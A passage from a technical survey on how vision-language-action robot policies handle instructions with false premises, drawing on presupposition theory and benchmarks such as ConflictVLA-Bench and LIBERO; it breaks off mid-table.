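False premises are the hardest of the three. If the user asks for the bowl to go in the microwave, but the kitchen has no microwave and every written option mentions one, the only right response is "an option not listed here". A model that doesn't notice the problem may still give 0.85 to the plastic bowl option, and the robot will set off with the bowl. Some extensions of KnowNo exclude such cases. For example, *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) adapts the method to teams of robots and assumes that every task is feasible and every object is within reach.

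Policy steering has a better chance of detecting that the microwave is missing, since none of the predicted outcomes should show a bowl in one. But if "none of the above" is the only option left, the robot concludes that its policy can't do the task and asks a person to demonstrate the movement, which the person can't do without a microwave.

Adding false premises to the calibration set is necessary but not enough. If they make up 5% of the cases, a robot allowed a 10% error rate can get every one of them wrong and still meet its target. It would be better to give "not listed" its own threshold, calculated only from cases in which it was the right answer. The robot would then keep that option in at least 90% of similar false-premise cases, whatever their share of the total. It would also keep the option more often when the instruction was sound, and so ask more needless questions, unless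 the underlying model could distinguish sound instructions from false premises.

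## Instructions that assume something false

An instruction has a false premise when it assumes something untrue of the scene. For example, "Put the mug in the dishwasher" assumes that there is a mug to put there, but a housemate may have just walked off with the only one. The robot has to notice the mismatch and do something other than the task, because working out which mug the user prefers won't help.

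### What a sentence takes for granted

Philosophers call such assumptions presuppositions. Their classic example is "The king of France is bald." Bertrand Russell argued in 1905 that this sentence is false because it asserts, in part, that France has a king. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that the sentence presupposes a king without asserting that there is one, so if France has no king, it is neither true nor false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives the resulting definition, that one sentence presupposes another if the second is true whenever the first is true or false.

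Instructions are never true or false, so the definition doesn't apply to them directly. But a presupposition normally remains when a sentence is negated, and this test works for instructions too. "Don't put the mug in the dishwasher" still assumes that there is a mug, and "Don't turn off the monitor" still assumes that the monitor is on. Many of these assumptions come from particular words, including "the" and verbs such as "stop" and "continue". Someone who says "Stop stirring" assumes that the robot is stirring.

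Other assumptions don't come from a particular word. A person who says "Put the keyboard inside the cup" presumably believes that it will fit, although "Don't put the keyboard inside the cup" doesn't suggest that it would. Robert Stalnaker, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, proposed studying what speakers presuppose rather than what their sentences presuppose. His broader notion suits robots better, because a robot can't follow the instruction if the keyboard is too big, just as it can't if the cup is missing.

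Listeners often accept a presupposition that is new to them. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, observed that a missing presupposition "springs into existence" when someone says something that requires it and nobody objects, which is called accommodation. For example, a listener who hears that all Fred's children are asleep accepts that Fred has children. A robot should often do the same. If a user in the living room asks for the mug in the dishwasher, the robot can accept that the mug is there and go to the kitchen.

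However, accommodation changes only what the people in a conversation take for granted. Lewis contrasts conversation with baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls doesn't turn them into four. Likewise, assuming that a mug is in the dishwasher doesn't put it there. *HEAL* (2025) describes language-model planners that make this mistake. When an instruction involved a washing machine or a TV missing from the list of objects in the scene, the models often inferred that it must exist because the task needed it, and they included it in their plans. The ideal response was to reject the task or return an empty plan.

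Lewis also gives a good reason not to count "the mug" as a false premise when two mugs are on the counter. On his account, "the pig" refers to the most salient pig, the one that stands out in the situation or the conversation, even if there are others. If the user has just put one of the mugs down, "the mug" probably means that one. The phrase is ambiguous only when neither mug stands out.

### Five kinds of false premise

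| What is wrong | Example | A suitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| The named object is absent | "Give me the rubber duck", with no duck in the scene | "I can't see a rubber duck." |
| A spatial relation does not hold | "Take the mug to the left of the kettle", with the only mug on the right | "Do you mean the one on the right?" |
| The action is impossible | "Put the keyboard inside the cup" | "The keyboard won't fit." |
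| The command contradicts itself | "Give me the red wooden block without touching it" | "I can't pick it up without touching it." |
| The goal is already achieved | "Turn off the monitor", with the monitor off | "It's already off." |

All but the second example come from Yeke and colleagues, who use the term "false premise" only for goals that are already achieved. *VLN-NF* (2026), a test of robots that navigate buildings by following instructions, uses the term for targets that don't exist. *COMMET* (2025), a household robot system, separates missing targets from objects in an unsuitable state, such as a full container, and doesn't sort its cases by premise. Two robots with the same score on "false premises" may therefore have faced different problems.

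Detecting each kind of false assumption also requires different abilities. A robot can detect that an instruction contradicts itself from the words alone. It has to compare the words with the scene to find that an object is absent, and judge sizes to see that a keyboard won't fit in a cup. To recognize that a goal has already been achieved, it must read the state of an object, which can be hard if, for example, a dark screen might be either off or asleep.

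Planners handle some kinds of false assumption better than others. Pooled results from Yeke and colleagues' tests show that the six main planners withheld execution in 41% of cases with an absent object and 24% of those with contradictory commands, but only 12% of those where the goal was already achieved. They did so for 9% of physically impossible actions, although the test had just 50 such instructions. The low rate for achieved goals is odd, since "It's already off" is the easiest of these replies for a user to accept.

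### A formal definition

Hou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ConflictVLA-Bench*, give a definition that covers most of these kinds at once. It uses three sets of conditions:

- P(x) contains what the instruction x assumes and requires.
- W(E, s₀) contains the relevant facts about the scene E in its starting state s₀.
- C(E) contains the physical constraints, including what the objects allow a robot to do with them.

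An instruction conflicts with its scene if no feasible execution starting from s₀ can satisfy all the conditions in P(x), W(E, s₀) and C(E) together. For example, an instruction to put the keyboard in the cup conflicts with the scene because the keyboard is too large to fit.

The monitor is harder to classify. If P(x) contains only the required result, that the monitor is off, a robot can satisfy it by doing nothing, so there is no conflict. If P(x) also contains the assumption that the monitor is on at the start, no execution can satisfy it. The definition allows either reading, but Hou and colleagues treat false spatial relations as conflicts, and those also concern the scene before the robot moves. The negation test also suggests a conflict. In practice, the robot's response matters more than the label. The robot should say that the monitor is already off and leave the power button alone,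 because pressing it would probably turn the monitor on.

*Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) includes the instruction "Put the doll in the cup" in a scene where the cup already has something in it. The robot succeeds if it takes that object out and then puts the doll in. Because the robot can do this, the instruction doesn't conflict with the scene under the definition. The instruction also doesn't assume that the cup is empty, since "Don't put the doll in the cup" doesn't suggest that it is. The robot can empty the cup, but it can't change whether the monitor was on earlier.

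The full cup is still a state conflict in the broader sense, since the scene isn't ready for the task. Whether the robot should empty the cup without asking depends on its contents, which might be another toy or somebody's coffee.

The definition has two limits outside a simulator. It depends on the complete facts about the scene, so a mug hidden behind the kettle counts as present. The robot may have to look before it can tell that the mug is there. The definition also doesn't rule out an instruction to put a dirty mug among clean dishes, because that is feasible.

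### How ConflictVLA-Bench works

Hou and colleagues built their benchmark from 40 LIBERO tasks, changing each instruction but not the scene, so that the two no longer matched. If the original task was to put a bowl on a plate, the new instruction might name a teapot that isn't there, or describe the bowl as being on the wrong side of the plate. It might also ask for something the objects don't allow, or add a demand that contradicts the first. These changes cover every kind of false premise in the table above except a goal that has already been achieved.

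The instructions also vary in structure, with one or more steps and one or more faults. After automatic checks, people inspected every conflict and removed those that weren't real, for example because the supposedly missing object was in the scene. This left 1,413 conflicts. Each has two prompts, one with only the instruction and one that adds a direction for the policy to check the instruction's premises, for a total of 2,826 test cases.

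Each conflict run is paired with a valid run, in which the same policy attempts the original task from the same starting state with the same type of prompt. If the valid run succeeds and the conflict run doesn't, general incompetence is a less likely explanation for the failure, because the policy can do the original task. With five starting states for each case, there were 14,530 rollouts for each of eight policies.

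Besides completion rates, Hou and colleagues compared the movements in each pair, using three main measures:

- *Target approach* is how far the robot's hand closed in on the original object, as a share of how far it did so in the valid run. If the hand started 40 cm from the bowl and got within 2 cm in the valid run but only within 10 cm in the conflict run, the score is 30/38, or 79%.
- *Early trajectory similarity* compares the path of the hand over the first 20 actions. A program lines up the two paths, allowing for differences in speed, and finds the average distance d between them. The score is exp(−d / 10 cm), so identical paths score 100% and an average gap of 2.7 cm scores 76%.
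- *Action suppression* is how much smaller the movement commands were, on average, than in the valid run. It is 0% if they were at least as large and 100% if the arm received no command to move.

A robot that recognized the problem and stopped at once would score zero for target approach and 100% for suppression.

### What the eight policies did

These results are for the standard prompt. The last three columns cover only conflict runs that failed although the valid run had succeeded.

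| Policy | Valid task completed | Original task completed under conflict | Target approach | Early similarity | Action suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.5% | 77.2% | 58.6% | 65.3% | 19.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3% | 71.1% | 64.0% | 69.4% | 19.3% |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.0% | 69.1% | 67.4% | 73.4% | 32.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1% | 63.2% | 67.7% | 75.0% | 19.9% |
| UniVLA | 84.1% | 59.5% | 70.2% | 80.6% | 20.1% |
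| π0 | 93.1% | 57.6% | 68.8% | 74.0% | 13.3% |
| π0-FAST | 83.4% | 44.8% | 74.1% | 84.5% | 17.8% |
| OpenVLA | 78.7% | 22.5% | 68.7% | 76.1% | 37.0% |

Every policy completed the original task less often when the instruction no longer described it correctly, so the changed words had some effect. But seven of the eight still completed it in more than 40% of runs, and π0.5 did so in 77.2%.

The effect also depended on the kind of conflict:

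| Conflict | Valid task, average of the eight | Original task under conflict, average of the eight | Original task under conflict, π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contradictory command | 90.5% | 69.9% | 93.8% |
| Absent object | 89.8% | 64.3% | 76.8% |
| False spatial relation | 89.7% | 51.0% | 79.4% |
| Impossible action | 91.6% | 46.6% | 59.0% |

Contradictions made almost no difference to π0.5, which completed 95.0% of the matching valid tasks. This may be because half of a contradictory instruction is often the original task. Impossible actions lowered the average completion rate most, but there is no sign that the policies held back more, since average action suppression was between 10.6% and 12.7% for all four kinds of instruction.

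### Failed Persistence

OpenVLA, the oldest of these policies, completed the original task in 22.5% of conflict runs, by far the lowest rate. But across all its conflict runs, the robot's hand covered an average of 76.5% of the usual approach to the original object. OpenVLA was also the least successful policy on valid tasks, so its low completion rate in conflict runs may largely reflect a general tendency to fail rather than a response to the conflict.

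Hou and colleagues use the term Failed Persistence for cases where the policy keeps pursuing a goal whose premise is false and fails only because of an error such as missing or dropping an object. A robot told to put a nonexistent teapot on a plate might reach for the bowl as usual, knock it over and run out of time. A tester who checks only where the objects end up will see that the bowl isn't on the plate and may conclude that the robot refused.

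A low completion rate is therefore not evidence that the robot refused. The robot may have stopped, but it may also have reached for the usual object and fumbled, or gone after something else. The difference matters for safety because a fumbled attempt can break things just as a successful one can. A better-trained version of the same policy might also fumble less and so complete more of the tasks it should not attempt.

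The movement data support this account, though some of the measures are weaker than they look. Both runs begin with the arm in the same place, and 20 actions don't move it far. If the hand normally moves 6 cm in a straight line during that time, an arm that never moved would still score at least 74% for early similarity, higher than π0.5's failed runs did. Target approach has a similar problem, since a hand that reaches for anything on a small table will usually get closer to the bowl too. Hou and colleagues don't report how similar the arm's movements are for two different valid tasks in the same scene, which would have helped separate persistence from the effect of the shared starting point.

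The low suppression scores show that the arms mostly kept moving. Even OpenVLA's failed runs had movement commands 63% as large as usual. The runs with the closest approach are the best evidence for persistence. For every policy, a quarter of the failed runs had a target approach of at least 89.8%, meaning the hand went almost as close to the original object as it did with a valid instruction. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the failures vary widely and don't count each one as persistence. Their data show that persistence is common but don't establish an exact rate.

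### Telling a policy to check first

The benchmark's second prompt tells the policy to check whether the instruction makes sense and to hold back if it doesn't. If this remedy worked, the policies would pursue the original task less when the instruction conflicts with the scene, and would still do as well on valid tasks.

The eight policies didn't consistently change in the intended direction. Target approach fell for only four, early similarity fell for three, and action suppression rose for four. No policy changed as intended on all three of these measures and on the similarity of the complete path. Hou and colleagues didn't test the differences for statistical significance, so the smaller ones may be noise.

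The prompt sharply reduced two policies' success on valid tasks. π0-FAST's success rate fell by 38.8 percentage points, from 83.4% to 44.6%, and OpenVLA's fell by 20.2 points. In the conflict tests, their completion of the original task fell by only 20.8 and 5.4 points. A tester who ran only those tests would have seen π0-FAST's completion rate drop from 44.8% to 24.0% and might have called the prompt a success.

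The most likely explanation is that these policies don't treat the extra sentences as a condition to evaluate. The prompt is then just unfamiliar text before a familiar command, much like the long explicit instructions in Xu and Wu's tests. Yeke and colleagues got far better results from prompts that let planners abstain, so the problem seems to be asking a policy that only outputs movements to do a planner's job. Developers can also train a policy to reject faulty instructions, but that requires examples of them.

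### Completing the original task as a charitable correction

The high completion rates have a more generous interpretation, because people misspeak and a good helper often does what they meant. If a user asks for the bowl to the left of the plate and the only bowl is on the right, moving that bowl is sensible, and it would be unfair to count it as a failure to respond to the conflict.

*Reference and Definite Descriptions* (Donnellan, 1966) explains when a listener can act on an instruction that misdescribes an object. Suppose somebody says "Bring me the book on the table", and there is no book on the table but there is one beside it. If the speaker had a particular book in mind, the description was only a way to pick it out, so the listener can bring the book from beside the table and ask whether it is the right one. But if the speaker has heard that someone left a book on an antique table,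 where nothing should be, the speaker means whatever book is on that table. If there isn't one, nobody can obey the order.

A charitable interpretation is therefore most plausible when an instruction gets a spatial relation wrong but the object the user named is present. If there are two bowls, though, the robot should ask which one the user means, because the false detail was supposed to tell them apart. When the named object is absent, the robot's choice depends on how similar the alternative is. A user who asks for a cup may be happy with a mug, but a bowl is a poor substitute for a teapot. When an action is impossible, the robot has little evidence of what the user would want instead, and when a command contradicts itself, the robot can't tell which half to drop.

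If the policies were correcting mistakes in this way, they should have completed the original task most often when only a spatial relation was false. On average, they did so more often for absent objects (64.3%) and contradictions (69.9%) than for false spatial relations (51.0%). π0-FAST was an exception, completing the original task in 68.6% of runs with a false spatial relation, about 45% of those with an absent object or a contradiction, and 20.8% of those with an impossible action. This is roughly the order we would expect if it were correcting mistakes, but only one of the eight policies showed it, so it could easily have another cause.

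The benchmark also makes charitable interpretation look more accurate than it would be in a home, where a user who asks for a teapot may well want one. Hou and colleagues produced each faulty instruction by altering a valid one, so a robot that always assumes the speaker meant the original task is right about which instruction was altered. It can guess the original task only because that task was in its training.

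Donnellan's listener checks with the speaker, a step that even a correct guess leaves out. If a policy moves the bowl when the user asked for the teapot and doesn't tell them, the user may not find out until later, perhaps after looking for the teapot. When an object is easy to bring back, the robot could act first and then ask, as the listener does with the book. Completing the original task should count as a charitable correction only if the robot has some reason to think the user meant it and tells the user about the change. None of the eight policies had a way to tell the user.

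### Policies tuned on the test's own scenes

All eight policies in Hou and colleagues' study were released versions that developers had prepared for LIBERO. LIBERO's tasks closely match the training demonstrations, as *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) also points out. Each policy had therefore been trained on the original task in the same scene where it received the faulty instruction. This probably made it unusually likely to attempt the original task, whether the scene or the familiar parts of the sentence prompted it.

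The 77.2% for π0.5 is therefore a poor estimate of how it would behave in an unfamiliar kitchen, where it may have no practised task to fall back on. π0.5 would also fail more often at everything there, as it did in RoboLab, so its completion rate with faulty instructions would be low whether or not it ever refrained from acting. Completion rates would thus be even less informative outside LIBERO, which makes comparing movements more important there.

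The evidence is also less varied than the number of conflicts suggests. The 1,413 conflicts come from only 40 tasks, about 35 per task, and how a policy behaves in one scene affects its results on all the conflicts from that task. The test did not include newer policies such as π0.7 and Gemini Robotics 2.5, or any system with a planner that could have answered the user.

*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) supports the main finding with separate experiments, in which two versions of GR00T started moving even when the instruction was infeasible. But those experiments also used LIBERO scenes. Paired valid and conflict runs in RoboLab would better test whether policies persist without a practised task, although researchers would need many more rollouts to collect enough pairs in which the valid run succeeded.

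## Whether the words or the scene choose the action

When a policy completes its usual task despite a faulty instruction, it may have missed the conflict. It may also have picked its target from the scene, so that the wording hardly mattered. To tell which, it helps to separate three claims about an instruction:

- *The instruction affects behaviour.* If the user says something else, the robot behaves differently in some way. It may drop more mugs, for instance.
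- *The policy represents the instruction.* An engineer who reads the activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to a movement, can tell that the user asked for the mug.
- *The instruction determines the action.* With a mug and a bowl on the counter, the robot picks up whichever one the user names.

A policy can represent the word "mug", and fumble more often when the instruction changes from "bowl" to "mug", yet still reach for the bowl every time. If changing the word doesn't redirect the arm when both objects are present, there is little reason to expect the arm to stop when the mug is missing. Even if part of the network registers that the requested mug is not in view, that signal can stop the arm only if it changes the movements. A separate program could still read the signal from the network's activations and halt the robot.

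### Reaching for a missing bottle

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, gave early evidence that policies rely on the scene. In one LIBERO task, the instruction is "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket." When they replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the gripper closed on the air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm followed almost the same path as before and took the salad dressing.

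These are individual examples, so they don't show how often each failure happens. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports a similar test in which the instruction named a different object in the same scene. In nearly all rollouts, the policy still carried out the original action on the original object.

### Naming another object in the same scene

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues measured this failure in four policies. They used LIBERO-Object, a part of LIBERO with ten scenes in which the robot puts a grocery item in a basket. Each scene contains six items, but its demonstrations show the robot picking up only one of them. They changed only the instruction, naming each of the other five items in turn. All the items were visible and within reach, and the training data included them. They also tested two of the policies on a real robot in six scenes.

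| Policy | Went for the original object | Went for the named object | Completed the original task | Completed the named task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 86.5% | 13.0% | 69.5% | 11.5% |
| π0.5, real robot | 80.8% | 10.8% | 74.2% | 5.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 96.5% | 1.3% | 90.9% | 0.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 94.2% | 4.2% | 90.8% | 3.3% |
| LingBot-VA | 96.3% | 1.8% | 84.4% | 1.3% |
| FastWAM | 98.3% | 0.5% | 95.0% | 0.0% |

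The robots usually completed a task, but it was the wrong one, so clumsiness can't explain these results. Learning to predict video didn't solve the problem, because FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which are world-action models trained to do this, still had it.

These results also bear on ConflictVLA-Bench, where π0.5 completed the original task in 76.8% of runs in which the instruction named an absent object. Here it completed the original task in 69.5% of trials with a feasible instruction. The two tests used different tasks, but the similar rates suggest that much of this persistence has little to do with conflicts between the instruction and the scene.

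### Following the new name through the network

Jiang and colleagues then examined the policies' internals to see what happened to the new name. They first checked that the words had some effect by replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence. π0.5's success rate on the original LIBERO-Object task fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. The words clearly affect behaviour, but the policy could often complete the task without a relevant instruction.

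Next they examined the movements while the network was still computing them. All four policies refine random noise into a movement over several passes, each through many layers. At every layer, they applied the policy's own output stage to the unfinished result, which gives a rough movement â. They compared it with the one for the original instruction, using the same images and the same noise:

D = average of (â_new − â_original)²

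Random sentences generally changed the movements most, followed by the names of other visible objects and then by the names of things outside the scene. So the new name reaches the part of the network that computes movements. But D measures only the size of a change, and an arm can shift its path a little and still end up at the old object. The measurements also come from a single successful rollout for each policy.

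They then used linear probes to test whether the activations identify the newly named object. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations while the network stays unchanged. It calculates a weighted sum of the activations for each candidate object and picks the object with the highest total. In π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, the probes identified the named object almost perfectly before and after the policies' fine-tuning.

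A successful probe shows that a simple calculation can extract the information from the network's activations. It doesn't show that the rest of the network extracts it, or that the policy has found the object in the image. The result is also less surprising here because the probes read the activations at the positions of the instruction's own words, where the word "milk" had just entered the network. A failure would have been more informative, since it would have suggested that the name was lost.

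Finally, they investigated why the name has so little influence on the arm. They used the network's attention to estimate how much each kind of input contributes to the movements. For π0.5, the instruction's share was 26% to 28% in LIBERO, about 2% in RoboTwin (a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots), and 10% on the real robot. In one example, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the attention from the object's name stayed on the tomato sauce.

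This last piece of evidence is weaker. An instruction has only a few words and an image has hundreds of patches, so a quarter of the total isn't obviously small. The share was also nearly constant across LIBERO's tasks, although π0.5 depends on the words far more in some of them than in others, as with the sauce. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these measurements establishes a cause, which would require changing the network and seeing what the arm does.

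### Two opposite effects of the same words

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the network. They swapped the positions of two objects in LIBERO-Object scenes and kept the instruction the same. Five of the six VLAs they tested almost always closed the gripper where the named object had stood in training. π0.5 usually did the same, but it sometimes reached the object in its new place.

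In π0.5, the words can influence the movements by two routes. On the grounding route, the part of the network that processes the image reads the words, which helps it pick out the named object, and the part that computes movements then reads the image. On the direct route, the part that computes movements reads the words itself. Zhang and colleagues blocked one route at a time and counted how often the robot reached the moved object in 200 attempts:

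| Condition | Reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 29 |
| Grounding route blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

So π0.5 can find the object and uses that information, but the direct route pulls the arm back towards the old position. In the original scenes, where both routes lead to the same place, the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct route blocked.

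The policies were also tested with a new instruction in an unchanged scene. OpenVLA-OFT and two others went to where the scene's usual task takes place. The π policies mostly went to where the newly named object had been in training, even though something else was there now. Either habit would make a robot reach for a missing mug, the first because the robot has always picked something up in that scene, and the second because training has linked the word "mug" to a location.

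This seems to contradict Jiang and colleagues' finding that π0.5 usually picked up the original object. A possible explanation is that LIBERO's scenes reuse some positions. If the original object stands where the newly named one stood in training, recalling that position leads the arm to the original object.

### Why policies follow the words in LIBERO-Goal

Policies look much more obedient in LIBERO-Goal, another part of LIBERO, where they reliably switch between tasks when the instruction changes. *When Vision Overrides Language* reports success rates with and without an instruction:

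| Policy | LIBERO-Object, with | LIBERO-Object, without | LIBERO-Goal, with | LIBERO-Goal, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.4% | 98.2% | 97.9% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 98.2% | 56.6% | 98.0% | 10.2% |

The difference comes from the training data. All ten LIBERO-Goal tasks share one layout, so the image doesn't show which one the user wants. A policy that always did the same task would succeed 10% of the time, about the same as these policies do without the words. In LIBERO-Object, each scene has its own task, so a policy can identify the task from the image alone.

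Behavioural cloning maximises the average of log π(a | o, l), which leads to the same conclusion. If every demonstration in a scene comes with the same instruction l, a policy that ignores l can reach the same average as one that uses it. If the scene comes with ten instructions, each paired with a different movement, a policy that ignores l has to spread its probability over all ten movements and gets a lower average.

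A high score is therefore evidence of instruction following only when the scene leaves the task open. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which introduced OpenVLA-OFT, credits the policy with good language following in LIBERO. Its LIBERO-Goal score supports that claim, but its 98.4% in LIBERO-Object does not. The problem also occurs outside LIBERO. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts at 24 simulated kitchen tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them.

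Even in LIBERO-Goal, the policies mostly use the words to select a task from their training. When Hou and Zhao gave π0.5 nine new instructions in LIBERO-Goal, all feasible and using objects already in the scene, its success rate fell from 97.0% to 30.0%. Across all their scenes, π0.5 failed all 260 attempts in which they changed only the destination, for example from the plate to the stove.

Vision-language-action models can also ignore prohibitions. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, gave OpenVLA instructions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove" in LIBERO-Goal. It carried out the forbidden task in 95 of 120 rollouts (79%) and completed no task in the other 25. It completed 78% of tasks with plain instructions, so adding "not" made no detectable difference.

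A probe could still distinguish "not" from equally short neutral words, perfectly at an early layer and less well at later ones. The policy therefore represented the prohibition but carried out the task anyway. None of its training instructions in LIBERO-Goal contained "not", so it had never had to change its movements in response to the word.

### Remarks that are not instructions

A policy that does depend on the words can also react to the wrong ones. People often mention things in passing, and Moskalenko, Pugacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa*, tested what happens when such remarks come just before or after a command. These are their success rates for π0:

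| Added text | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 97.5% |
| One word, such as "moreover" | 91.6% | 97.4% |
| Random remark of 3–5 words | 77.9% | 94.8% |
| Equally short remark about where another object is | 55.6% | 85.9% |
| Random remark of 7–10 words | 44.8% | 84.9% |

In one LIBERO-Goal rollout, π0 picked up a cup when the command was "turn on the stove" with a long remark attached. The same remarks hurt performance much less in LIBERO-Object, probably because the scene there partly indicates what to do. A policy that seems unaffected by chatter may not be using the instruction much.

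Moskalenko and colleagues also had a language model remove the remarks before the command reached the policy. This helped mainly with random text, while remarks that mention objects in the scene or sound like commands remained difficult. A robot shouldn't always discard such remarks, because some are useful for the task. "The mug is in the dishwasher" is irrelevant if the user wants a plate, but a robot asked for the mug can use it to decide where to look.

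### Making the named object count

Most proposed remedies try to make policies follow valid instructions. *When Vision Overrides Language* introduced both a test, LIBERO-CF, which gives policies new but feasible instructions in LIBERO scenes, and a remedy called counterfactual action guidance. The remedy computes one movement with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

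a = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without)

Suppose the arm would move 10 cm to the left without an instruction and 6 cm to the left with one. If ω is 1.5, it moves 10 + 1.5 × (6 − 10) = 4 cm to the left, so the words count for more. The best version uses a second policy, trained without instructions, to compute a_without. These are the average results on LIBERO-CF:

| Policy | Named task, before and after | Original task, before and after |
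|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 13.2% → 21.7% | 60.9% → 36.2% |
| π0 | 9.6% → 10.4% | 45.0% → 25.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% → 2.1% | 78.6% → 41.0% |

The guidance did more to stop the robots from completing the wrong task than to get them to complete the right one. OpenVLA-OFT's gripper still touched the original object in 65.4% of rollouts, much as in Failed Persistence, although a tester who looked only at the last column might think the model had stopped pursuing the original task. The method also helps little when the words barely change the movement, since it can only enlarge a difference that already exists. It did better on a real robot, where it raised π0.5's success rate by an average of 17.2 percentage points.

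Zhang and colleagues object that exaggerating the effect of the whole instruction also strengthens the pull towards the old position. The same objection applies to IGAR, a method that shifts the network's attention towards the instruction. Their own remedy adjusts the two routes separately. At each pass, π0.5 predicts a change v to the unfinished movement, and they replace it with

v + a · v_g − b · v_d

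where v_g is the part of v that disappears when they block the image from reading the object names, v_d is the part that disappears when they block the direct route, and a and b set the strength of each correction. When objects had moved, this raised π0.5's success rate from 16.6% to 40.8% without further training.

Another approach is to include several tasks for each scene in more of the training data, as LIBERO-Goal does. After Hou and Zhao trained π0.5 on five new tasks and one original task, it scored 28% on the new ones. When they trained it on the new tasks and all 40 original LIBERO tasks, it scored only 4%. The policy could again succeed on the original tasks by looking only at the scene, so adding a few tasks that require the instruction may not be enough.

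All these tests use instructions that the robot could carry out, so they don't show whether the remedies help with faulty ones, and there is no strong reason to expect that they do. If the user asks for a teapot that isn't there, exaggerating the effect of "teapot" may send the arm somewhere else, but nothing in the method makes the robot stop.

### Hiding everything the user did not name

Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy on both kinds of instruction in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*. They first put a single object on a table and asked for a different one. π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 still picked up the object on the table, often in more than 75% of attempts. The models' fine-tuning demonstrations had all shown one object on the table and an instruction to pick it up, so grasping whatever was there had always been correct.

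Their system, OBEYED-VLA, changes what the policy sees:

1. A vision-language model lists the objects that the instruction mentions, such as the ketchup and the bin.
2. Another program outlines every object in the camera images, and the vision-language model selects the outlines that match the list.
3. The system blanks out everything else and converts what remains into a map of distances, which shows shape but not colour or texture.
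4. The policy, fine-tuned on such maps, produces the movements.

With seven other objects on the table, OBEYED-VLA picked up the named object in about 80% of attempts, while ordinary policies did so in less than 10%. When the named object was absent, OBEYED-VLA correctly picked up nothing in about 95% of attempts. π0.5 did so in at most about 40%, and the other policies in 10% to 15%.

Hiding irrelevant objects works because the vision-language model decides what is relevant, so the policy doesn't have to notice the conflict. If the ketchup is missing, the policy receives an image with nothing to grasp, and a habit of grasping whatever is visible does no harm. But the test counted every attempt without a pick as correct, whether the robot stayed still or waved its arm about. The system also can't tell the user why nothing happened. Hiding objects wouldn't help if the robot were told to turn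 off a monitor that is already off, because the monitor is there and would stay visible.

A separate monitoring program can also stop a policy. Srivastava and Aqlan trained a probe to identify from OpenVLA's activations which task the robot was carrying out, then compared that task with the current instruction. When they changed the instruction partway through a task, the monitor flagged 88% of the rollouts in which the robot didn't follow the change and 13% of the rollouts in which it did. A probe that used only the camera image and the instruction did about as well, so the monitor may not need access to the policy's activations.

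With prohibitions, however, the monitor raised an alarm in all 95 rollouts where the robot did the forbidden task and in all 25 where it didn't. It detected the task named in the instruction, whether or not the robot was doing it, and was no more useful than a program that searches the instruction for the word "not".

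## Keeping still when there is nothing to carry out

A robot has nothing to carry out when its user has said nothing, when its microphone has picked up somebody else's conversation, or when the instruction is impossible. If it cannot reply, it should leave its arm where it is. Jang and colleagues measured whether policies do this by sorting each rollout into one of four outcomes:

- *Completion.* The robot completes one of the tasks possible in the scene, whether or not anyone asked for it.
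- *Attempt.* It touches an object but completes nothing.
- *Motion without contact.* It touches nothing, but its hand moves at least 5 cm.
- *Non-start.* It completes nothing, touches nothing, and its hand stays within 5 cm of where it began.

A robot has kept still only if it never started moving. An arm that swings past somebody's face has not kept still, even if it touches nothing and finishes no task. The usual success rate can't show this difference, because it counts everything except the task the tester had in mind as a failure.

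### Why imitation does not teach a policy to wait

Every moment that a policy learns to imitate comes with a real instruction, so its training doesn't cover what to do without one. The arm is sometimes still in the recordings, but the instruction is present then too, so the policy can learn to stay still when it has an instruction to carry out.

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained several policies to put a green ball in a basket, using recordings that began with a pause of about 2.8 seconds before the operator moved. One policy, Diffusion Policy, never started moving in 106 of 110 rollouts. After he cut the pauses from the recordings, it failed to start in only 15 of 150. It had apparently learned to stay still at the starting position. *Diffusion Policy* (2023), which introduced the method, had argued that predicting a sequence of movements protects against this problem.

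Engineers therefore have a good reason to cut pauses. Cowling notes that OpenVLA froze during tests until its developers filtered out near-zero movements, and that Physical Intelligence's code removes idle moments from DROID. But keeping the pauses wouldn't teach a robot to wait for an instruction. SmolVLA, a small VLA that he trained on the uncut recordings, stayed still in 94 of 200 rollouts even though it had a valid instruction. To learn when to wait, a policy needs examples of the same scene with and without an instruction, in which the arm moves only when instructed.

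### Six policies without an instruction

Jang and colleagues tested six checkpoints, or saved versions of trained models, in LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one kitchen layout. They ran each instruction from the same 200 starting states with the same random noise, so only the words differed. The last three columns of this table give the share of rollouts in which the robot completed any of the ten tasks:

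| Checkpoint | Success with a valid instruction | Empty instruction | "do something" | "xxx" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
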